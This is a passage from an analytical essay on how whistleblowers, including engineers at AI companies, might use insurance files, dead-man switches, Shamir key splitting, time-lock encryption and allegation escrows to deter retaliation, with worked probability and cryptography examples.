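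Reporters also raise q when they say they intend to publish. Greenwald told Lake (2013) that Snowden had spread the archives around so that the stories would "inevitably be published", which reassured the public but weakened the threat. A reader of Schneier's blog had made the same objection to WikiLeaks' insurance file in 2010, arguing that the US government had nothing to lose because it expected WikiLeaks to publish the material anyway. Another reader replied that even a temporary silence gives the target time. That reader is right that time helps, since officials can use a few months to move an informant or close a security hole. But these preparations also reduce H, as a commenter on *The risks of a dead man's switch* pointed out about Snowden, so the threat weakens over time.

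Snowden did have some material with a low q, meaning that it would probably stay sealed if the United States left him alone. According to Lake, Snowden did not want journalists to publish anything that would expose undercover staff, or the technical blueprints of the NSA's surveillance network, because other states could use the blueprints to monitor their own citizens. But his reasons for withholding this material also make it harder to believe that he would have let it be released after his death.

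Anyone who relies on a sealed file faces a version of this problem. If reporters think the public should see the contents, the target will expect them to publish eventually, so q is high. If they think the contents would do harm, the target may doubt that they will carry out the threat, so p is low. The best material for deterrence would badly embarrass the target, hurt nobody else, and be something the reporter is content to keep secret forever. Whistleblowers want to expose wrongdoing, so they will seldom have much material like this.

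### How to show that a file is no bluff

In *WikiLeaks Insurance File*, the security specialist Schneier (2010) suggested that WikiLeaks should have encrypted each document in its first insurance file with a separate key. It could then have shown that the file was not a bluff by asking an outsider to pick a document at random and publishing only that document's key.

The method works because the owner cannot swap the encrypted documents after handing them out and does not control which one the outsider picks. Opening a few documents is more convincing than opening one. If half the documents are filler, a single random pick will look genuine half the time, but five picks will all look genuine only about 3% of the time. A friend posing as an outsider could defeat the test by picking a document the owner had prepared. One reader suggested making the choice with the last digits of the next day's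 trading volume on a stock exchange, which neither side can rig.

The test makes the opened documents public. Because each document is encrypted separately, it also reveals how many there are and roughly how long each one is, though the contents of the rest stay secret. A random sample shows what a typical document is like, but H may depend on the most damaging one. If only one of 1,000 documents would seriously damage the company, five random picks have a 0.5% chance of finding it. The employer learns that the reporter has real company records, most of which may be dull. It doesn't learn whether the release mechanism works or the key is safe, so the test does little to establish p or q.

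The random pick could also land on something the owner cannot responsibly publish, such as a list of informants, and refusing to open it would look like an admission of bluffing. A reader raised this problem under Schneier's post. Others proposed the simpler method of sending the key privately to the target, and Schneier replied, "Good point." The US government had the originals and could check the file page by page, and the public did not need to be convinced.

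Giving the target the key privately has a drawback, because the target then knows exactly what to prepare for. Another reader noted that US officials may not have known everything WikiLeaks had, and that Assange may have preferred to leave them guessing. A target that doesn't know what a file contains may imagine something worse.

Either kind of proof is dangerous for an employee, because a company that can read even one document can check its records to see who opened it and when. WikiLeaks was a known publisher and had little to lose by proving what it held, but an engineer who does so may give the company the evidence it needs to fire them.

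### People who want the file to come out

The model has only one opponent, but a real reporter may have several. In 2013 Schneier wrote that in Snowden's position he would worry more about people killing him to get the documents released than about people killing him to keep them secret. Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* suggested that the danger came from people who wanted to hurt the United States or cause chaos, and that lone individuals were more likely than rival governments to try to kill him.

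The most popular reply among readers of both sites was that the switch gave the United States a reason to keep Snowden alive, since it would suffer from the release no matter who killed him. Techdirt added that the world would blame Washington for his death in any case. But the United States could not easily guard a man in a Moscow airport. One of Schneier's readers observed that it now had a stronger reason to capture him before anyone else could kill him, and Snowden was trying to avoid capture.

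Others replied that the supposed killers would need a good idea of what was in the archive, since it might damage them too, and that they would have easier ways to get it. Anyone able to kill Snowden could probably force him to hand over the files or bribe one of the people holding them, and a foreign intelligence service would rather have the secrets to itself than see them in the newspapers. These points are fairly persuasive about governments, but less so about someone who just wants to cause trouble and doesn't much care what the documents contain.

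Greenwald's narrower trigger, violence by the United States, is a more direct answer. If the archive opens only when the United States is responsible, a third party gains nothing from killing Snowden unless it can also frame the United States. But someone has to find out who killed him, which a dead-man switch cannot do. A person who investigates before releasing the archive may take months, reach the wrong answer or never reach one, all of which lowers p.

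A file that opens when something happens to its owner gives anyone who wants the contents a reason to make that thing happen. As far as anyone knows, nobody tried to kill Snowden for his archive, but the risk is more realistic in an ordinary workplace, where the trigger is much easier to set off. Suppose a file opens when its owner loses their job. A competitor, or an investor betting that the company's shares will fall, could get the documents by anonymously telling the company that the employee had copied them. A reporter who is tired of waiting may also be tempted to provoke their own dismissal and let the file go out as though the company had caused it.

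### Why a dismissal makes a poor trigger

Unlike a death or an arrest, retaliation at an AI company is usually open to dispute, as the OpenAI dismissals were. It can also be gradual, and outsiders may not learn of it for a long time.

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024. According to a lawsuit he filed in June 2026, his supervisor abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim says he had repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot Grok. xAI and its parent, SpaceX, did not immediately comment, and a court may take years to decide the case.

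If Kim had left a sealed file with an escrow agent, the agent would have had trouble deciding when to open it. In September 2025 the agent would have had only Kim's word that the company had retaliated. Waiting for a judgment would have given the company years to prepare, and by then the documents might have described a version of Grok that no longer existed. Opening the file as soon as Kim alleged retaliation would have avoided the delay but let him release it whenever he liked. A company that expects a reporter to have that freedom gains little by treating the reporter well. An agent for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed would have had the same trouble, because the company disputes their claim that it punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

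The model gives a rough estimate of how often the agent must recognise retaliation for the threat to deter it. With H still at 100, B at 20 and q at 0.1, suppose that the probability of release rises to 0.6 if the agent recognises a dismissal as retaliation and stays at 0.1 otherwise. If the agent recognises every case, retaliation adds 50 to the company's expected loss, as before. If the agent sides with the company in two out of three cases, retaliation adds only about 17, which is less than B, so the threat fails. To deter, the agent has to recognise more than 40% of retaliatory dismissals. This may be difficult because the company chooses when to dismiss someone and what reason to give, and it holds most of the evidence.

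Gradual retaliation is even harder to deter. Suppose the company takes five small steps, such as removing the reporter from a project, leaving them out of meetings and then passing them over for promotion. Each step is worth 4 to the company and raises the chance of release by only two percentage points, because no agent would open a file over a missed meeting. The expected loss from each step is only 2, so each is worth taking. After all five, the company has gained the full 20 for an expected loss of 10. Exclusion from jobs after the reporter leaves is even less visible, since people who are turned down for a job seldom learn why.

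To deter retaliation, the employee has to tell the employer about the file, which reveals that they have copied company material or arranged for someone else to hold it. This raises B, because the company now has a security reason to want them gone. It also gives the company a believable explanation for firing them that has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for mishandling information. Whether or not that was true, it could say the same about almost any employee with an insurance file. The file might also provoke retaliation by leading the company to sue to get the material back.

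B may also include the effect on other staff. According to CBS News, the dismissed researchers said that their firing would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns, which OpenAI disputed. If an employer does want to frighten others, one engineer's file will deter it only if the harm from releasing the file outweighs the value of everyone else's silence. A reader of Schneier's 2013 post predicted that the United States would go after Snowden despite his file, to teach future leakers that nothing would protect them.

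A release may also harm someone other than the person who retaliated. Kim's lawsuit claims that Musk expected xAI to test its models for safety and that the supervisor flouted those instructions. If so, a file proving it would have threatened the supervisor personally and might have been a strong deterrent. In many other disputes, a manager gets rid of a critic and the scandal hurts the company. To deter retaliation, the threat then has to reach someone senior enough to care about the company's losses and to overrule the manager.

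Companies have more to lose from bad publicity just before selling shares, so H can be high for a few weeks and much lower afterwards. Claims Journal notes that Kim filed his suit in the week of SpaceX's planned stock market debut, the largest ever. But he made his accusations in open court, without a sealed file. An employer that fires someone already has to expect such accusations, so a file deters only to the extent that it adds something the dismissed person could not otherwise say or prove.

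### After the threat has been used

Once the documents are out, p and q are both 1, so the left side of the inequality is zero. The threat of release then no longer deters the company from suing the reporter or warning other employers about them.

A reporter who has already been fired has little reason to carry out the threat. Publishing won't get their job back, and they may face a lawsuit over the documents and lose their remaining leverage. An employer that works this out will think the reporter less likely to publish. An automatic switch avoids this problem by releasing the documents without a further decision from the reporter. But the reporter may later want to settle the dispute, and if they can turn the switch off, the company can press them to do so.

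Releasing the file in instalments would preserve some of the threat. If each document has its own key, as in Schneier's test, the reporter can open a few after each act of retaliation and hold back the rest. This also suits gradual retaliation better than a single release does. But it makes the reporter look less like a witness and more like someone issuing demands, which may be a crime.

A release can give little protection, as the case of Rafael Moreno's colleagues shows. Forbidden Stories and its partners published their first articles based on Moreno's work in April 2023. The next month, two gunmen broke into the apartment of his cousin Yamir Pico, a journalist who had worked with him on the river investigation. They told Pico he would be dead the next time he touched the subject, according to *The plunder of the San José de Uré river* (Delpuech, 2023). They took his computer, his notes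 and two USB sticks that Moreno had given him. Two days later, Pico fled the country with his family.

In August someone killed the 22-year-old son of Walter Álvarez, another journalist who had accompanied Moreno on reporting trips. Álvarez said he could see no reason for the killing except to silence him, though he had already stopped investigating. A month later he received a message saying he would soon be keeping Moreno company. A year after Moreno's murder, the police had arrested nobody.

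The articles had not yet covered the river in detail, so the attackers may still have hoped to stop that part of the story, but Forbidden Stories published it in October 2023. If the USB sticks had held the only copies, the raid might have worked. The deposit again preserved the investigation, but it did not protect the people connected to it. This may be partly because exposure has few consequences. If articles in 32 media outlets lead to no arrests, people who are willing to kill may not set H very high.

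### What the SafeBox Network can tell us

The SafeBox Network uses a somewhat different kind of deterrence from the one Greenwald described. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How a Group of Paris-Based Journalists Are Saving Investigations from Oblivion*, SafeBox project manager Fanny Toubin says the message to attackers is that there is no point in attacking the journalist, because the investigation will come out "no matter what".

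In the simple model, that would be a mistake. If the story comes out either way, p and q are almost equal and the threat is empty. But the network also aims to reduce B. Someone who kills a journalist to stop a story gains nothing if the story survives, and still risks prison. This is usually called deterrence by denial, rather than deterrence by punishment. Its great advantage is that the journalist can keep publishing without weakening it. It fails when the attacker wants revenge or wants to frighten other journalists, because the death serves those purposes whether or not the story appears.

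The network also adds some punishment. Forbidden Stories' *SafeBox Network FAQ* argues that silencing a journalist will be "counterproductive", because a story that would have run in one local outlet will appear around the world. In the model's terms, the attacker loses much more if the journalist dies than if the journalist lives.

A network's promise to publish can also be more believable than one person's. Forbidden Stories had completed some 20 projects by 2024, according to GIJN, so anyone who doubted that it would publish could check its record. Publication is still not certain, because the staff take up an investigation only if they judge it feasible and relevant.

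According to Forbidden Stories, 80% of members publicize their deposits to deter threats. Some use banners on social media, and others put stickers on their cars. Members can also mention the network when they ask the subject of an investigation for comment, as GIJN's *Using the SafeBox Network to Protect Stories* (2026) describes. This is probably the most useful method, because it informs the person with the most reason to stop the story.

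It is much harder to say whether any of this prevents attacks. Laurent Richard, who founded Forbidden Stories, says visibility often works as a deterrent, and members say their enemies "will think twice". Toubin made a more modest claim in 2024, that many members felt "less isolated and more supported". That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether attackers are deterred. The network has more than doubled since then, from about 110 users, so threatened journalists evidently find it worth joining, though they might join just to keep their work safe.

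Neither Forbidden Stories nor GIJN cites a study that measures whether depositing material affects attacks on journalists, and such a study may not exist. The effect would be hard to measure. Journalists join Forbidden Stories' network because they are in danger, so members might be attacked more often than other journalists even if membership reduced their risk. Journalists who announce their deposits may also differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are already better known.

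Murders are also too rare to show quickly whether membership deters them. Suppose that 250 members each faced a 1% chance of being murdered in a given year, and that membership had no effect. On average two or three would die, but in about 29% of years there would be one death or none, which could easily be mistaken for successful deterrence. Researchers could learn more by counting threats, which are far more common, before and after members announce that they have joined. Even then, some journalists might join when the threats were at their worst, and the threats might have eased anyway.

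Results from the SafeBox Network would transfer poorly to AI companies. Its members fear being killed, abducted or jailed by people who want to stop a story. An AI company that fires an engineer may want to stop a disclosure, but it may also want to protect its secrets, end an argument or get rid of someone it considers unreliable. Making sure the information survives removes only the first motive.

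## How do dead-man switches and split keys work, and how do they fail?

In the simplest conditional release, a reporter encrypts a file, hands out copies, and gives the key to one confidant with instructions about when to release it. Prost (2022), in *Inheritance and Blockchain*, studied how people can leave digital currency to their heirs, which also requires keeping a key secret now and passing it on later. The first solution Prost considers is to have a lawyer seal the key in an envelope and "hope for the best".

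A confidant can respond to any event a person can recognise, including a dismissal that looks like retaliation. But the arrangement depends on one person, who must keep the key safe, stay alive and reachable, and resist threats and bribes. Prost adds that if the practice became common, thieves would start to target lawyers.

A dead-man switch replaces the confidant with a timer. A server emails the key to a list of recipients if the reporter goes, say, 14 days without logging in. The reporter then depends on whoever runs the server instead of on a friend's courage or judgment. Because the server must be able to send the key without the reporter's help, it has to store the key in a usable form, which an intruder or a dishonest operator can copy. The server also has to keep running after the reporter dies, and it may shut down before it sends the key if the hosting company bills the reporter's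 credit card.

### Splitting the key

A reporter can use threshold sharing, which splits the key among several holders so that a set number of them can rebuild it and fewer learn nothing. This avoids handing out extra copies of the key, which would give thieves more chances to steal it. Most systems still use the method that the cryptographer Shamir published in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*. The paper begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each scientist needs only a single number.

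The method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, while a single point lies on many different lines. Suppose a reporter wants any two of three holders to be able to recover the secret number 11. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 21 becomes 4. The reporter picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line

f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

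The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- Holder 1: 11 + 5 = 16
- Holder 2: 11 + 10 = 21, which becomes 4
- Holder 3: 11 + 15 = 26, which becomes 9

If holders 1 and 2 meet, they can subtract holder 1's share from holder 2's to get 4 − 16 = −12. Adding 17 gives the slope, 5. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's share gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope, 9 − 4 = 5. Subtracting it twice from holder 2's share gives 4 − 10 = −6, and adding 17 gives 11 again.

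From their own share, Holder 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16; if it were 1, the slope would be 15, and so on through all 17 possible secrets. Each secret goes with exactly one slope, and the reporter chose the slope at random, so every secret is still equally likely. A faster computer doesn't help, because one share contains no information about the secret.

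A real system replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key. To require three holders instead of two, it uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need more complicated curves.

Shamir's original method does not detect a false share. If holder 2 hands in 5 instead of 4, the calculation gives 10, and nobody can tell that this is wrong until the file fails to open. If the reporter publishes a hash of each share in advance, anyone can check the shares later. Li, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) point out in *Send Message to the Future?* that this works only if the person who split the key is honest, since false hashes would make honest holders look like cheats. A reporter who wants the file to open has no reason to publish false hashes.

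### How many holders to require

Suppose a reporter splits a key among five people. Each has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning someone else gets their share, and a 20% chance of being unreachable when the trigger occurs. For now, assume these risks are independent from one holder to the next.

If any three holders can rebuild the key, a premature release requires at least three compromised holders. The chance is

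10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The three terms cover the cases of exactly three, four and five compromised holders. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, and five ways to choose four. The release fails if at least three holders are unreachable. The same calculation, with 20% in place of 5%, puts the probability of that at about 5.8%. The results for other thresholds are below.

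| Shares needed | Chance of premature release | Chance of failed release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 67% |

A single confidant with the whole key would have a 5% chance of premature release and a 20% chance of failed release, so requiring three of five shares is better on both counts. The choice between requiring two shares and three depends on the file. For a personal statement that would embarrass only the employer, a reporter might require two, accepting a 2.3% chance of premature release to make release almost certain. Requiring three is easier to justify if the file names vulnerable people.

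Requiring every holder's part of the key gives each holder a veto, but the key can't be recovered if any one part is lost. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three parts. One trustee lost his, so nobody could read the result and the association had to void the election (Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). NDTV reported that the association then changed the rule to require only two of the three. With the example figures above, this change would cut the chance of failure from 49% to 10% but raise the chance of premature release from about 0.01% to 0.7%.

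### Renewing the shares

The 5% is also incomplete without a time period. If it is the chance of compromise in a single year, and the reporter never changes the shares, each holder has a 40% chance of being compromised at some point in ten years. A thief can collect the shares years apart, and the chance that at least three of the five get out over the decade is about 32%.

Shamir's remedy is to give the holders new shares from a different line that has the same secret. In the small example, the reporter could switch to 11 + 2x, which makes the new shares 13, 15 and 0. A thief who combines holder 1's old share, 16, with holder 2's new share, 15, will calculate the secret as 0 instead of 11, because the two points lie on different lines. The thief now needs enough shares issued at the same time. If the holders renew their shares every year, and a thief who breaks in during one year doesn't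 keep that access, the ten-year chance of premature release falls from 32% to about 1.2%.

The reporter may be in prison or dead when the shares are due for renewal, but more recent versions of the method let the holders renew them themselves without rebuilding the key. Each holder picks a random line that equals zero at x = 0 and sends the other holders their points on it. Everyone then adds what they receive to their old share. The secret stays the same because all the additions at x = 0 are zero.

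Holders also have to destroy their old shares, including any in backups, and nobody can verify that they have. Renewal doesn't help if someone has already collected enough shares to rebuild the key, because the key stays the same.

### Pressure on all the holders at once

The low figures depend on the holders' risks being independent. A reporter's friends may all work for the same company, live under the same government and store their shares in the same password manager. One lawsuit could name all five, or one software flaw could expose all their shares.

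If a single event has a 2% chance of exposing every share in a given year, the chance of premature release that year is at least 2%, about 17 times the figure for independent holders. Adding more holders does not reduce that risk. A single event could also prevent release, however many holders there are. For example, a threat of prosecution might persuade all five to stay silent.

Holders in different countries and professions who don't know each other are harder to pressure together. But they may find it harder to contact each other or agree on whether the trigger has occurred.

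### Opening a file on a fixed date

A reporter may want a file to open on a certain date without trusting anyone to open it. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed hiding the key behind a calculation that takes a roughly known amount of time.

The maker of the puzzle multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product, n, along with a starting number, a, and a number of steps, t. The solver squares a, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, for t steps in all. The maker has also published the sum of the key and the final number, so the solver can subtract the final number to recover the key. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one.

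The maker, who knows p and q, can take a shortcut, but a solver who cannot factor n has to do every squaring. Suppose p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77. Starting from 2 and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. This is the same as raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker can instead divide this exponent by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut replaces ten squarings with one small calculation, and it saves far more work when t is in the trillions.

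Once the maker has destroyed p and q, the reporter doesn't have to trust anyone to keep the secret, but someone has to run a computer continuously to solve the puzzle. A ten-year puzzle takes ten years from the day the computer starts. The timing also depends on future hardware, which nobody can predict. In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35, which was meant to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing, and another team solved it soon after. Rivest described both solutions at a conference that year in his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. In their original paper, Rivest and colleagues had thought puzzles were best suited to delays of less than a month.

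Wang (2026) notes in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* that nobody can cancel a puzzle after handing it out. A puzzle alone is therefore useless as a deterrent, because the file will open whether or not anyone harms the reporter.

Rivest and colleagues also proposed a method that needs much less computing, in which several independent agents publish a new secret every hour. A sender can lock a message with a secret that the agents will publish at a given hour. The agents never see the message or store anything for the sender.

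A public network called drand now makes something similar possible. Its members, who include companies and universities, jointly produce a new random value for each numbered round, every few seconds. The value comes from a threshold signature, a digital signature that requires a set number of members to cooperate. With a suitable type of encryption, anyone can lock a file today so that the signature for a future round will open it. The unlocking time is accurate to within seconds, and nobody has to run a computer for years to open the file.

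The reporter has to trust that fewer members than the threshold will collude. If enough did, they could produce the signatures for future rounds early and open every file locked to those rounds. The network must also still be running on the chosen date. Li and colleagues criticise earlier networks that supplied keys on a schedule because they gave members no reward for honesty and no protection against an attacker who resets their clocks.

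With drand too, the trigger can only be a date. To make a dead-man switch, the reporter could give a friend a new locked copy every month, each set to open in six weeks, and have the friend delete the old one. If the reporter stops sending copies, the last one opens. But a friend who keeps an old copy can read it when its date arrives, so the reporter again depends on one person.

### Paying strangers to hold the shares

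A reporter with no suitable friends can pay strangers to hold the key shares. Several projects have tried this on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain jointly). Ethereum runs smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and enforce deadlines without a single operator who could switch them off. Anyone can read what a smart contract stores, so people still have to hold the shares, and the contract can only reward or punish them.

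In 2018 two such projects, Kill Cord and Kimono, appeared independently. *ETHTID* (Stengele, Raiber and colleagues, 2021) describes both as splitting a key with Shamir's method and paying the holders to publish their shares at a set time. Kill Cord also lets the owner postpone the release by checking in, which makes it a dead-man switch. Stengele and colleagues found that Kimono had been abandoned, a warning to anyone planning a release years ahead that the software may not last until then.

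In ETHTID, a system by Stengele and colleagues, a council of holders creates the key jointly, so nobody has the whole key before the release date. Any number of people can lock messages with the public half of the key, and all the messages become readable when enough council members publish their shares. Stengele and colleagues calculate that a council could have more than 200 members. The trigger is a date, and the system is meant for uses such as sealed bids. They acknowledge that they cannot stop council members from communicating privately and rebuilding the key early.

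Sarcophagus, another dead-man switch on Ethereum, encrypts a file in two layers. Only the intended recipient can open the inner layer, and only a paid holder, whom the project calls an archaeologist, can open the outer one. The owner must renew the outer layer by each deadline. If the owner misses one, the archaeologist removes that layer and the recipient can read the file. A dishonest archaeologist can let the recipient read the file early but cannot read or publish it. The owner has to choose the recipient in advance, and a recipient who loses their key can never open the file.

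When strangers hold the shares, the main safeguard is a financial penalty. *Decentralized Privacy-preserving Timed Execution in Blockchain-based Smart Contract Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) describes a design in which each holder pays a deposit and loses it for publishing a share early, submitting a false one or failing to appear. The owner picks the holders at random and keeps their identities secret, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe. A holder who advertises for bribes also risks losing the deposit, because anyone who reports them receives part of it.

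A deposit deters only bribes smaller than the holder's expected loss. Suppose each of five holders has deposited $10,000 and sees a 10% chance of getting caught for secretly selling a share. The expected loss is $1,000, so an attacker could buy the three shares needed for a little over $3,000. Paying three holders to stay silent would cost more, just over $30,000, because everyone can see who failed to publish and the penalty is certain. A large AI company could easily afford either sum. Prost (2026), in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, considers collusion by pooling shares undetectable because it leaves no trace.

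If anyone can register as a holder, one attacker can also pose as several strangers by opening many accounts, and collect enough shares to rebuild the key. Deposits make this more expensive but do not rule it out.

### Silence is not retaliation

A timer can detect that the signals have stopped, but not why. Prost notes that an inheritance service with a short delay may hand out the estate of someone who is travelling or in hospital, while one with a long delay makes heirs wait even when the person has died. For a reporter, a short delay risks a premature release, and a long one gives the people responsible more time to prepare or to destroy evidence.

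Even a very reliable person will probably miss a deadline eventually. If a reporter checks in weekly for ten years (520 check-ins) and has a 0.1% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss is about 41%. Requiring three misses in a row would prevent most accidental releases, but the switch would still trigger if the reporter spent a month in a coma.

An attacker who wants the file to come out can also cause the silence by blocking the reporter's internet access or attacking the server until the deadline passes. On a blockchain, they could bribe the operators who process transactions to ignore the reporter's check-in. Prost recommends a waiting period of several weeks, because the attacker would have to keep paying for longer.

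Someone who wants the file to stay sealed can keep checking in after the reporter is dead or in prison, if they have obtained the reporter's password by theft or by force. No technical proof of life can prevent this, since the reporter can hand any password or device to someone else.

A dead-man switch works particularly badly when an engineer is fired. The engineer can still log in from home, so the switch doesn't release the file. The engineer could deliberately stop checking in, but publishing the file would be quicker. If the engineer can log in only from a work phone, the company may trigger the release by taking the phone back, without meaning to silence anyone.

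A system triggered by anything other than silence or a date needs someone to report the event. Ternoa, a French start-up, proposed a contract that would read official death registers. In *Inheritance and Blockchain*, Prost objected that hacking a register or bribing an official would be easier than breaking the encryption. No public register records retaliatory dismissals. The system Wang describes relies on a verifier, such as a notary, to confirm the event, and its security analysis assumes that the verifier is honest.

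*On the Heritage of Crypto Assets* (Prost, 2022) replaces the single verifier with a crowd. Anyone can stake money on a claim that a person has died, and once the total reaches a threshold, a waiting period begins. If the person makes a transaction during that period, the process stops. But one rich witness can reach the threshold alone, and a person too ill to respond may be declared dead. The system also pays people when someone dies, and in 2026 Prost warned that the payments must be small enough not to give anyone a reason to kill.

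His 2026 design therefore requires a second step. After the waiting period, the paid holders release one half of the key, and someone close to the owner must supply the other half. That half comes from a glass disc with three to five copies. The microscopic surface of each copy yields the same number. If none of the people keeping a copy takes part, the process stops, so a false alarm releases nothing by default. Nobody has built the discs, and Prost's figures for them are estimates. A reporter could get a similar safeguard with ordinary encryption by giving half the key to a trusted friend and the other half to the switch. This greatly reduces false alarms, but the release will fail if the friend is dead, frightened or wrong about what has happened.

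### Could mathematics replace the holders?

In 2013 the cryptographers Garg, Gentry, Sahai and Waters introduced witness encryption, which could in theory remove the need for key holders. The sender locks a message to a mathematical statement, and anyone with a proof of that statement, called a witness, can open it. A reporter might lock a file to the statement that the registrar has digitally signed a death certificate in their name. Until the registrar signed one, nobody would be able to open the file, so there would be no key holder to bribe.

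No general version appears to be practical yet. Several early designs relied on algebraic tools that other cryptographers later broke. Newer designs have better foundations but need far too much computing and storage, even for simple statements. Some also depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems are under fresh scrutiny. By December 2026, a panel of cryptographers had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such developments.

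Encryption to a future drand round can be seen as a narrow form of witness encryption, in which the network's signature serves as the proof. It is practical because the condition is simple, but it relies on the network's members, who are somewhat like the holders of a split key.

Even an efficient general version would not solve the trigger problem. The essay *Time-lock encryption* notes that it is hard to imagine how abstract mathematics could observe an assassination. A file can respond only to a digital record of the event, and someone has to create that record. If the record were a death certificate, the reporter would have to trust the registrar instead of the holders. If the event were a retaliatory dismissal, a court or some other body would have to sign a finding.

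### A copied file has to stay sealed for decades

Nobody can recall an encrypted file once other people have copied it, as WikiLeaks found in 2011 when a published passphrase opened old copies of the diplomatic cables. A reporter who settles with an employer, or realises that the file endangers a colleague, can destroy the key and ask the people holding shares of it to destroy them. But the reporter cannot check that they have done so, and other people still have copies of the encrypted file. If the file names junior staff, it may need to stay unreadable for the rest of their careers, perhaps 40 years.

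AES-256, the encryption standard that WikiLeaks apparently used for its first insurance file, is well suited to this because no known attack is much faster than trying every key. A large quantum computer could search faster but would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, a 39-digit number. In July 2026 Anthropic's models found new weaknesses in reduced versions of AES, which scramble the data fewer times than the full standard. According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), the findings compromised no system in use.

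The key also has to be random. A passphrase someone made up is usually far easier to guess than a random 256-bit key. To be as hard to guess, a passphrase needs about 20 words drawn at random from a list of 7,776.

In many files encrypted with AES, the weaker point is how the key is shared. To avoid having to meet the recipient, the sender often encrypts the AES key with the recipient's public key and attaches it to the file. RSA, the best-known older system for this, is secure only while nobody can factor a large number into its two primes. Anyone who factors it can recover the AES key and open the file without breaking AES.

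The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of an AI agent on 3 September 2026, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits 16 days later using the company's model Claude. Weis's calculation took ten days and used as much computing as one graphics processor does in about 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in a system like AES.

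Older files often used 1,024-bit RSA keys. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break these keys. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor them (Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Anyone who kept a copy of a file protected by such a key may soon be able to read it, whatever the reporter and the holders have done since.

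The 2,048-bit RSA keys now in common use remain unbroken. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times harder than Weis's calculation, so a million graphics processors would need about a million years. But this assumes nobody finds a better method in the next 40 years. A large quantum computer would provide one, although the largest number the site lists as factored by the relevant quantum method is 21. The US standards agency, NIST, plans to phase out RSA keys of this size between 2030 and 2035.

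The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argued in July that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is already replacing its older public-key systems and can test the new ones first. This helps a bank or a messaging service, which can update its software, but not a reporter whose file is already on other people's hard drives.

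Some automated schemes raise the same concern. Sarcophagus uses public-key encryption for both layers and keeps the file on a storage network designed to be permanent. If someone breaks those keys in 2045, they can read a file whose owner lost interest in it in 2028. Shamir's method avoids this weakness because a thief with too few shares learns nothing, however much computing power they have. But emailing the shares under RSA encryption reintroduces it, since an eavesdropper can save the emails until RSA can be broken. Choosing a random AES-256 key and delivering its shares on paper in person is safer, though each renewal then requires another round of visits.

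## Can a third party hold a report until others come forward?

An allegation escrow holds a report until another one arrives. This trigger is simpler than retaliation because the escrow agent receives the reports directly. A dead-man switch can detect only silence, and someone has to judge whether a dismissal was retaliation. *Information Escrows*, by the legal scholars Ayres and Unkovic (2012), proposed the arrangement mainly for sexual harassment at universities. For example, a student can deposit a complaint about a professor and ask the agent to hold it until two more complaints about that professor arrive. The agent then forwards all three together.

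### The disadvantage of going first

People hesitate to make the first complaint partly because they fear retaliation. One accuser is also much easier to dismiss as a liar or a crank than three. People may also be unsure whether what happened to them was wrong. A student might not know what to make of a professor's lingering hug until other students describe the same thing. Economists call this kind of deadlock the penguin problem, after hungry penguins that wait at the edge of the ice because none wants to dive first in case there is a killer whale in the water.

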